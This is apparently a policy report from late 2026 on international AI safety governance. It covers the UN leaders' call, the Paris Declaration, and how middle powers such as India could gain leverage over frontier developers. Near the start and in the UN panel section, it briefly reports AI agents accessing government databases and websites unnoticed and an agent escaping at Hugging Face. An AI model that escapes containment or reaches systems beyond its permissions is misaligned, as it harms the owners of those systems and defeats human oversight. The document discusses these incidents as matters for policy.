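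More cases came out within a week. On 23 September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who had signed the call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission in the middle of the year. The company had not noticed at the time, according to *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026).

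These incidents strongly support sharing reports of what went wrong, but give less support to the leaders' first request, testing before release. More tests of dangerous agents would give the agents more chances to escape unless developers also improved containment. The leaders did not mention containment or how companies use models internally before release.

### What the leaders asked for

The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation". They wanted qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks. Independence matters because a developer has a reason to pass its own model. Access matters just as much, because an evaluator who can use only the finished chatbot may ask about nerve agents, get a refusal, and learn little about what information the model could provide. Testing a version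 without safeguards could reveal this.

It is unclear who would make the testing mandatory. A company can drop a rule it has set for itself, so testing would be truly mandatory only if a state required it, and the leaders did not explicitly ask governments to legislate. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the request as one for "binding safety measures", a reasonable reading that goes slightly further than the text. A binding duty would be awkward for Albanese and Carney, whose governments had both backed away from binding AI rules at home.

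The second request was for governments and regional organisations, such as the EU, to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. Suppose an AI agent being tested in California gets into a hospital's records in Nairobi. Under a working system, the developer would tell the American authorities, who would warn Kenya in time for the hospital to find evidence of the intrusion and fix the security flaw. The leaders did not define a serious incident, set a deadline or decide who should receive the reports. Vietnam's law does all three for incidents there, so these points are not especially hard to settle, but getting the American government to pass on the reports would be harder.

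In the same request, the leaders asked governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation, but they promised no money for it. This may be the most valuable part of the text for Kenya or South Africa, since few countries can afford their own version of Britain's AI Security Institute.

Finally, they asked UN member states to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" with three functions. It could set standards, such as how to test whether a model helps with biological weapons. It could enable verification, which might mean checking that a developer ran the tests it reported. It could also convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold, such as being able to break into a well-defended network without human help.

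A capability threshold is better than South Korea's compute threshold because it measures what governments fear, but it is much harder to apply. Governments would have to agree on a test, and the developer would have to disclose the result, perhaps for an unannounced model. The leaders proposed only that the states should then meet, and did not suggest that the meeting could order a developer to stop.

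The signatories also did not ask anyone to slow down. Støre came closer in the Finnish press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), where he said that frontier development must go at a pace that lets people keep control of it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, welcomed the appeals for pacing and coordination that week but wrote that the situation needed practical solutions (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). That is a fair criticism of the proposed institution, which would take years to create, but a less fair one of incident reporting, which the signatories could start among themselves at once.

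### The signatories

| Region | Signatories at the launch |
|---|---|
| Nordic and Baltic countries | Jonas Gahr Støre (Norway), Alexander Stubb and Petteri Orpo (Finland), Mette Frederiksen (Denmark), Kristrún Frostadóttir (Iceland), Kristen Michal (Estonia), Edgars Rinkēvičs (Latvia) |
| Rest of Europe | Ursula von der Leyen (European Commission), Friedrich Merz (Germany), Micheál Martin (Ireland), Maia Sandu (Moldova), Rob Jetten (Netherlands), Pedro Sánchez (Spain) |
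| Middle East and Central Asia | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani (Bahrain), Kassym-Jomart Tokayev (Kazakhstan), Hakan Fidan (Türkiye), Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan (United Arab Emirates) |
| Africa | William Ruto (Kenya), Cyril Ramaphosa (South Africa) |
| Asia-Pacific and North America | Anthony Albanese (Australia), Mark Carney (Canada), Lawrence Wong (Singapore) |

News reports give different totals for the signatories because the list mixes people, countries and an EU institution. The 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries plus the Commission, probably by subtracting von der Leyen from the 22 names, which counts Finland twice.

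Zeff and colleagues describe the push for controls as the work of a club of Western leaders. This is true of the organisers but less true of the signatories, since seven of the twenty signatory countries, including Kenya and Kazakhstan, are outside the West.

The absences are more serious. Stanciuc lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as non-signatories. South Korea, Vietnam, Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan are also missing from the launch list. Other leaders could still endorse the text after the launch, but by early December there was no public sign that India or any other large developing country had done so.

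### Positions at the General Assembly

Speakers mentioned AI in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. The table groups some of the main positions, based mainly on statements collected in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026).

| Position | Governments | What they wanted |
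|---|---|---|
| International control | The call's signatories, including Türkiye | Testing, shared reports and perhaps a new institution; Türkiye also wants a UN convention |
| Control without gatekeeping | Pakistan, Barbados | No monopoly on access for a few countries; a say for every state in the rules |
| National choice | India | Freedom for each country to build and use its own models |
| A larger share of the benefits | Bangladesh, DR Congo, Malaysia, South Korea | Technology, skills and a part in decisions |
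| Development before precaution | Nigeria, Argentina | Use of AI without fear-driven rules; in Argentina, no regulation in advance |

Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called for a UN convention on AI. The best reason for a treaty is that competition discourages restraint. A developer that holds back a dangerous model may lose customers to one that does not, and a government that restrains its own companies worries that they will lose customers to foreign ones. A shared duty under a treaty would reduce that fear, and it would also cover an AI agent that starts in one country and does damage in another.

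The United States is the obvious obstacle. On 23 September the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China is more open to international oversight if it takes place within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). A convention without the United States would not bind OpenAI's home country, so it would have done little about the summer's incidents.

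Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said his country took proposals to pace frontier AI seriously, but he also said, "Pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." A slowdown could preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when it begins. Other countries would then have to buy the strongest models on terms set in Washington or Beijing, and the US export order of June 2026 had just shown how quickly that access can disappear. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a relevant precedent for Pakistan and India. It recognises only five nuclear-armed states, and neither country signed it.

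Dar's objection is a good reason to attach conditions to a slowdown, such as guaranteed access to models that have passed their tests, but it does not show that poorer countries would be better off without a slowdown. The leaders who signed the call acknowledged the problem when they asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap between countries", but they did not guarantee access to these models.

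India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly on 26 September that India believes in "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem", including its own models. He also warned that misuse of AI could sharpen bias, and said that a technology that had promised hope had become a source of anxiety (Prokerala, 2026, *Jaishankar backs national control over AI at UN*). Earlier that week, he had chaired a meeting of Global South countries in New York, where he said that AI must not create new divides (Hindustan Times, 2026, *AI must not create new divides, Jaishankar tells Global South*).

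The best argument for India's position is the risk of depending on foreign models. A country with its own models can train them properly in its own languages, decide which public services should use them, and keep them running when a foreign government changes its export rules. But the right to shape its own ecosystem does not protect a country when a model from abroad breaks into its computers. On its own, that right would also allow the United States to leave OpenAI's models untested.

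India could have defended that right and still signed the call. The requests concern frontier models, which no Indian company builds, and the wording on access to expertise is close to what India asks for at every summit. So its reasons for staying out were probably diplomatic, although this is a guess. India was seeking better access to American models, and it prefers to help write international texts rather than endorse other countries' drafts. The government also did not commit to an AI law at home until October.

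Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said that developing countries must become "partners in innovation, not merely customers and markets", according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). He objected to countries supplying land, water and energy for data centres while most of the profit goes elsewhere. DR Congo's prime minister made a similar point about cobalt. The fairness argument is strong, and governments that control minerals or electricity also have something to bargain with. Demanding a larger share of the benefits need not conflict with safety rules. A country that hosts data centres could ask for both a share of the computing power and an account of what the developer runs there.

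Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, put development before precaution. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," he said. He accepted that AI could be used to wage war, but pointed to what it could do for health care, education and farming. In a country short of doctors, delaying a good diagnostic tool can lead to deaths that nobody records as the result of a safety rule. That is a powerful argument against slow approval of useful medical software, but a much weaker one against testing a hacking agent before release. Nigeria's own policy is also more cautious than his speech, as its draft duties on AI providers show.

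Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objected to regulation on principle, because it gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". Officials can abuse that power, and the inventions they prevent go unnoticed. India's permission requirement of March 2024, which followed a chatbot's answer about the prime minister, shows that the worry is reasonable. But Milei also promised limited liability for companies that operate AI agents. Opponents of preventive rules usually rely on courts to make companies pay for harm afterwards. If Argentina weakens that remedy too, a hospital whose records an agent destroyed could have to bear most of the cost.

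Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, cited the Hiroshima AI Process and said Japan intended to host an AI summit soon. She was defending the voluntary system Japan already relies on. Seven weeks later, she signed a more detailed text in Paris.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

The General Assembly had already created two permanent bodies for AI in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. They assess the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but do not prescribe policy. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind MeitY's Guidelines, is a member.

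The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident gave governments with no AI testers of their own an account of the escape by scientists who did not work for OpenAI. But the panel has no power to inspect a laboratory or demand an agent's logs, so it depends on what companies and national institutes are willing to disclose.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting for governments, with companies, researchers and civil society also taking part. The first took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. It gives every UN member a chance to be heard, as Barbados requested, which smaller groups of rich countries cannot do. Its co-chairs publish a summary, but the meeting cannot make binding rules.

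Kirti Vardhan Singh, India's junior foreign minister, represented the country in Geneva and said it was committed to safe, secure, trustworthy and inclusive AI, according to IANS's *India remains committed to shape safe AI future* (2026). Almost any government could say the same, and India would contribute more by sending the panel evidence from within the country, such as test results in Indian languages or reports of attacks on its banks.

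Neither the panel nor the Dialogue can do what the call's organisers want from a new institution. The panel could advise on where to draw a capability threshold but could not check whether a model had crossed it. The Dialogue convenes states, but on a fixed date. A meeting planned for May would be too late if a developer found in January that its model could design a pathogen.

The Security Council can meet at short notice and make decisions that bind every UN member. France used its presidency of the Council to hold the meeting of 23 September, the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France argued that AI is a matter of international security because it makes expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. The argument is convincing, but the United States and China can each veto a binding resolution,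 and after Kratsios's speech there is little doubt that Washington would vote against a global regulator.

### What happened by December

The first important response came from Washington on 29 September, when the heads of the largest AI companies and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen writes that the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. This falls well short of the independent evaluation and shared reporting that the 22 leaders had requested eight days earlier.

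The main follow-up was in Paris on 9 November, when nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which cites the September call by name. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway had also signed the September call, while France, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had not. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face, but not Google or Meta. India, China and the United States did not sign the declaration.

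The Paris text is more detailed, and in places better. The developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use", which covers the period before release that the September call did not cover. They also acknowledged the danger of people removing the safeguards from open-weight models. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. Those results could be useful to an Indian regulator with few testers, even though India did not sign.

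The Paris text is weaker on independent evaluation. The September call had described testing as mandatory, but in Paris the developers promised only to "support" outside evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing practice. A company could therefore decide that a particular model did not need it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA said the agreement lacked enforcement power, and there is indeed no penalty for breaking it.

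Another passage commits the signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. This commitment has little value unless a country has such standards for frontier models. Britain signed the declaration, and less than four weeks later its business secretary opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release.

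Norway has followed up its own appeal most actively. *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026) reports that its government was writing an AI safety strategy in October. Norway has also made frontier AI safety its main priority for 2027, when it will chair digital cooperation among the Nordic and Baltic countries (Nordic Defence Sector, 2026, *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair*). On 12 November Norway and Britain said they would explore closer work between their AI bodies on testing and evaluation. Their *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) creates no legal obligations. These are small steps, and no government has yet announced formal negotiations on the international institution.

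Britain may have the next opportunity to start negotiations. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, told the General Assembly that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes India, to seek a single set of global principles and standards for AI. The United States and China are also members, so a G20 agreement would cover far more frontier developers than the Paris text does, but it would need US consent.

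In November India signed a different kind of agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, with the United States and other partners. It is meant to protect supplies of critical minerals, chip design and energy networks for AI (Hindustan Times, 2026, *San Francisco Declaration*). This is consistent with Jaishankar's speech, because India needs those supplies to build its own models. It also suggests that the organisers of the September call would be more likely to persuade India if they backed their promise of access with something concrete, such as computing time for Indian testers or early warnings for CERT-In.

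## What middle powers can do about models built elsewhere

The September call and the Paris declaration give governments no way to make an unwilling frontier developer change its plans. To do that, a government has to control something the developer needs, such as customers, chip-making equipment, electricity or trusted test results. Several middle powers control a large share of one of these, but none controls enough to dictate terms alone.

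### Conditions on market access

A government can forbid the sale of a model until its developer meets a condition, such as handing over safety test results. Any country whose customers developers want can try this, even if the developer has no laboratory there. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* argues that a British law must have international scope, because developers work in many countries and models cross borders easily. Brookings notes that access to the European market has already changed how large American technology companies behave.

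A condition on selling a model in a country fails if the developer would rather lose that country's customers than comply. It also doesn't cover any model the developer never sells there, including one it keeps for internal use.

### Chip-making equipment and memory

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials. Their governments could refuse to license exports bound for data centres whose owners reject safety rules.

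Such an embargo would be a very powerful threat, but it would take effect slowly and hurt some of the most important exporters in the countries that imposed it. Processors already in use would keep running, so it would do little about this year's models. Washington has its own leverage over ASML's machines because they contain American parts, and the American company Micron also makes high-bandwidth memory.

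Brookings argues that Europe, Japan and South Korea should not treat their positions in the chip supply chain as "instruments of pressure", because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid. This is right for ordinary safety rules, since no government should disrupt the world's chip supply to get a test report.

Other countries are trying to gain a place in the supply chain. Bennett School (2026) describes Vietnam's plan to raise its share of global chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 to 8 per cent in ten years. That would bring in business, but customers could replace Vietnam far more easily than they could replace ASML.

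### Data-centre sites and energy

Developers also need land, electricity and permits, and some are building abroad to get them. One large data centre in the Stargate project, which serves OpenAI, is under construction in Abu Dhabi. A host government could require the operator to report large training runs, admit inspectors and keep a way to shut the site down in an emergency.

Before construction starts, the company can threaten to build its data centre elsewhere. Once it has spent billions it cannot move the building, so the host government gains leverage, but changing the terms then would deter the next investor. The conditions therefore belong in the original contract. Even then, they apply only to what happens on the site. Hosting a data centre that runs models for users gives a government no control over a model that the developer trains in Texas. The United States can also set its own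 conditions when it licenses advanced chip exports.

### Independent evaluation and neutral verification

Britain has the strongest position in testing. The Carnegie Endowment describes the AI Security Institute's early access to Mythos as a way to find vulnerabilities before such systems reach critical infrastructure. It also says a British industry of more than 12,500 people has grown up around the Institute. According to Reuters, Britain said in April 2026 that it would work with France, Germany and Canada on AI security, and its technology secretary said many countries wanted to learn from the Institute's work.

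A good evaluator can tell a government things that the developer missed or preferred not to publish. But the evaluator has a reason to be tactful, because it fears losing access to unreleased models. Access also does not guarantee that its findings will be published. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) says he complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report.

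Verification means checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to train models above a certain size. Each would want proof that the other had complied, but neither would let its rival's engineers inspect its data centres. Inspectors from a third country could compare each site's power use and chip records with its declared training runs, then report only whether the runs had stayed within the limit.

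Switzerland and Singapore are plausible candidates to help verify a limit on AI agreed by the US and China, because both deal with Washington and Beijing. tomsmilton, in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, wants Britain to develop verification tools to gain economic and diplomatic influence. The US and China have so far agreed only on a channel for communication, so there is no limit to verify yet, and inspectors could miss a secret data centre. The tools are still worth developing early, because neither government is likely to accept a limit without a way to catch the other cheating.

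### Shared purchasing and model-building

Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which countries share the most expensive parts of AI development, such as large training runs and testing, and keep national control over how they use the results. Japan and South Korea would begin this sharing with Europe. The first project could build on Noetra, a Japanese venture with 44 investors that is developing models for robots and factories.

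Much of the money would come from public purchasing. Public authorities in the EU spend about €2 trillion a year on goods, services and works, compared with up to €10 billion in public funding for the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". If governments promised to buy the coalition's products, companies could borrow against those orders. Joint contracts could also improve safety, for instance by requiring developers to disclose test results before any participating hospital or electricity company bought their models.

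Europe has succeeded and failed at this kind of cooperation before. Airbus had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had a standards association, little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

Brookings expects a serious effort to cost several hundred billion dollars, far more than European and national funds can now provide. Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so the US government could still interrupt its supply. The shared models would be a useful fallback in a crisis, but owning them would not make anyone else's models safer. If the coalition reached the frontier, it would add another developer to the race.

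### What India holds

India's strongest leverage over foreign AI companies is its large number of users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in February 2026 that 100 million people in India used ChatGPT every week, more than in any other country except the United States. These users probably add much less to OpenAI's profits than their number suggests, because in November 2025 the company began offering Indians a free year of a low-priced subscription. But it made the offer to win future customers, and it would lose them to competitors if it left India.

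India also has growing leverage over data centres. In October 2025 Google said it would invest $15 billion over five years in an AI hub in Visakhapatnam. In December Microsoft promised $17.5 billion for cloud and AI by 2029, and Amazon promised $35 billion by 2030 across all its Indian businesses. The February 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell abroad from Indian data centres. The tax holiday would have been a natural opportunity to ask those companies for incident reports in return.

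India's technology workforce gives it less leverage over foreign AI developers than its size suggests. Nasscom put that workforce at about 5.8 million in 2025, but the government cannot sensibly threaten to stop Indian engineers from working for foreign laboratories. It could hire a few dozen of them to test models in Indian languages, which would give developers a reason to cooperate. India has no company as important to the chip supply chain as ASML or SK Hynix, and its border dispute with China makes it an unlikely neutral inspector.

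### An illustrative coalition

In a hypothetical example, five countries want a developer to carry out a safety test that costs 100. Each country brings the developer 30 in profit, and one test would satisfy all of them. The developer will withdraw from the countries that demand the test if its total profit from them is less than 100.

| Countries that demand the test | Profit at stake | Profit after paying for the test | Developer's choice |
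|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | −70 | Withdraw |
| 2 | 60 | −40 | Withdraw |
| 3 | 90 | −10 | Withdraw |
| 4 | 120 | 20 | Test |
| 5 | 150 | 50 | Test |

One country acting alone loses the product, while five together get the test. But four are enough, which creates a temptation to stay out.

Suppose the test makes the model safer everywhere, and each country values that at 10, whether or not it demanded the test. A country loses 2 by enforcing the demand and 20 if the developer withdraws the product. If four others have already joined, the fifth gets 8 by joining and 10 by staying out, so it stays out. If exactly three others have joined, it gets 8 by joining and nothing by staying out, so it should join. If only two others have joined, it loses 22 by joining, because the developer withdraws from all three.

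The risk of that loss could stop a coalition from forming. A country that thinks it is equally likely to have two partners or three would lose 7 on average by joining, so it will wait, and the others may wait for the same reason.

Governments can remove most of this risk by writing laws that take effect only after four countries have passed them. Many treaties come into force in a similar way. The fifth country could still benefit without passing the law, but the other four could give it a reason to join by keeping the detailed test results to themselves.

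India's choice between a code and a law matters most when the coalition needs one more country. If India and three others pass laws, the developer has 120 in profit at stake and runs the test. If India adopts a voluntary code instead, the developer can ignore it and keep its Indian profit. Only 90 is then at stake, so the developer leaves the other three countries rather than run the test. If the Indian market later grew to 45, laws in India and two other countries would be enough, because they would put 105 at stake.

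A weak law would be little better than a code. If each country could fine the developer only 5 and could not stop sales, all five fines would total 25, and the developer would pay them instead of spending 100 on the test. South Korea's small fines have this weakness, although its power to suspend a service partly makes up for it.

The outcome also depends heavily on what governments ask for. It might cost a developer 10 to hand over the results of tests it has already run, so India could demand them on its own. India would need a coalition to demand something more expensive, such as several weeks of access for independent testers before release. The cost would rise again if every country wanted a different test, so coalition members would need to accept one another's results.

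### Independence and safety

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, offers four strategies. A country can specialise in one part of the AI supply chain, align with the United States or China, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using technology from several countries. Chatham House considers complete independence unreachable, and the Brookings figures support that view.

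Both think tanks are mainly concerned with dependence. Their advice could keep a hospital's software running during a trade dispute, but a country that followed all of it would still be exposed to a pathogen designed with a foreign model. Some of the strategies may conflict with safety. A country that has aligned itself with Washington will find it harder to make demands of American developers than one that has hedged and can cope with losing a supplier.

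In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), the Astralis Foundation expects AI that can automate AI research within a decade, and fears severe harm from misuse, loss of control and an extreme concentration of power. With the investment firm Macroscopic Ventures, it planned to give about $10 million to people working on how middle powers can gain leverage, use it for safety and help the great powers coordinate.

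The foundation's list of ten countries, which is not fixed, includes Britain and Singapore but not India. Brookings mentions India only as a country that could join later. These choices are reasonable for a coalition built on chips or existing test laboratories, but a coalition that relied on market access would be much weaker without India.

British Progress' *The new AI taskforce should have one mission* takes a different view of leverage. It argues that Britain should be useful enough that Washington and the developers both benefit from its continued access to AI, and resilient enough to cope if that access ends. This is a good way to keep access but a less promising way to win safety concessions, because a country that depends on being useful will hesitate to refuse anything.

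### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain takes over the G20 presidency at the Miami summit in December 2026. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham presented the country as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). His government now calls its proposal the Manchester Compact. Mercer (2026) stresses in *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* that other governments have not agreed to it, and reports that the AI Security Institute is due to publish standards for discussion before the summit.

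On 30 November, Burnham told MPs that developers would have to report incidents quickly and that independent experts might work inside the laboratories to check how they manage risk. He said people in the leading laboratories had told him intervention was needed. He also quoted a letter in which the Institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though the Institute called this highly uncertain.

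Embedded experts would improve on tests that begin when a model is nearly finished, because they could see how the developer contains the model during training. They would need a protected right to report what they find, or the developer could redact their evidence too.

The G20 is an awkward place to negotiate such a compact because it works by consensus. In September 2026, under the American presidency, its members agreed on technology principles meant to speed up innovation, investment and growth, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). A compact that needs the same governments' approval could easily lose its independent checks. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of a Politico report, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles.

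Britain has also chosen to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This keeps it from having to act alone, as the single country in the example does. But Britain then puts no pressure on developers through its own market, and other governments may wonder why they should commit first. A British law that took effect once several partners had passed similar ones would avoid both problems.

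### American retaliation and differing interests

Brookings expects even a carefully presented coalition to provoke the United States. Washington could attach conditions to exports of advanced processors, tighten cloud contract terms, restrict semiconductor trade or use security relationships to discourage members. Rogers (2026) observes in *Britain’s chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth* that the Trump administration turns to tariffs when other governments reject its demands, and that it boycotted the 2025 G20 summit.

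The threat is serious, since trade pressure has already made Canada drop a tax. Brookings recommends that members stockpile processors, buy from several suppliers and make sure they can move their work between cloud providers. Chatham House's *Safeguarding the UK against economic coercion* (2026) looks for lessons in how Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and South Korea protect themselves. The EU, for example, has had a law since 2023 that lets it respond to economic coercion with trade restrictions. A coalition could also provoke Washington less by applying the same rule to Chinese developers and asking for little at first. None of this would help much if members abandoned the first country Washington punished.

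Middle powers could well struggle to act together, because their interests differ. The Netherlands and South Korea want to sell equipment and memory, the United Arab Emirates wants data centres, and India wants affordable access and its own models. Brookings points to distrust between Japan and South Korea over technology transfer, and to rivalry among EU members over where to put computing centres. It suggests giving countries access to shared resources in proportion to what they contribute, and deciding major allocations by a large majority so that no single member can block them. A safety agreement could be simpler, since countries with different industrial plans can all benefit from a warning that an AI agent has entered their hospitals' computers.

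### Chinese models that anyone can download

Conditions on market access work only when there is a seller the government can turn away, and people in India can use Chinese open-weight models without buying anything. If strict conditions drove American developers out, many users would probably switch to these models, whose safeguards they could remove. India would then lose good products and become less safe.

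Free alternatives strengthen a government's bargaining position in one way, because losing access to an American model would do the country less harm. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) urges middle powers to make open-source AI a national priority. That would make them more independent, but open models with dangerous capabilities would be no easier to withdraw if they were built in Britain or Japan.

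Governments can still regulate banks, hospitals and cloud companies that use a downloaded model, and many Chinese developers also sell online services that a regulator could suspend. These measures would cover most ordinary use but would not stop a criminal with a private copy. Only the developer or the Chinese government could have prevented that, by testing the model and withholding its weights.

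### An agreement against superintelligence

Some campaigners and British parliamentarians want a ban on building superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose parties would not build superintelligence and would prevent anyone else from doing so in their territory. They would also assist, or at least not impede, "reasonable measures" to dissuade and prevent its development in countries that had not joined. Only parties could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence without supervision. India may be uncomfortable with that last rule because it has faced similar restrictions on nuclear technology as a country that never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

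The draft is a general treaty, but middle powers could adopt something like it among themselves. They would give up little by promising not to build superintelligence, since none of them is close to doing so. Refusing to host the work would be more useful, because developers could not then escape a future American or Chinese ban by moving abroad. The group still could not stop a laboratory in California or Beijing. The strongest pressure it could apply would be to restrict the supply of chip-making equipment, but that would take years to have its full effect and could provoke both the United States and China.

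Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead on guardrails through the G20 but needs the United States and China. Any ban would need both countries, as would limits on training. Their support matters much less for sharing incident reports or requiring test results as a condition of sale. Middle powers can start doing these without either government's agreement, although Washington could forbid its companies to comply.

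Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that a crisis could make governments willing to reach the larger agreement, and recommends preparing treaty texts and agreed "red lines" in advance so that governments can adopt them quickly. Middle powers could prepare these now and test the verification tools on their own data centres. A small crisis might then lead to a better agreement than governments would write in a panic. The plan offers much less protection if the first crisis is an epidemic or an AI system that people can no longer shut down.
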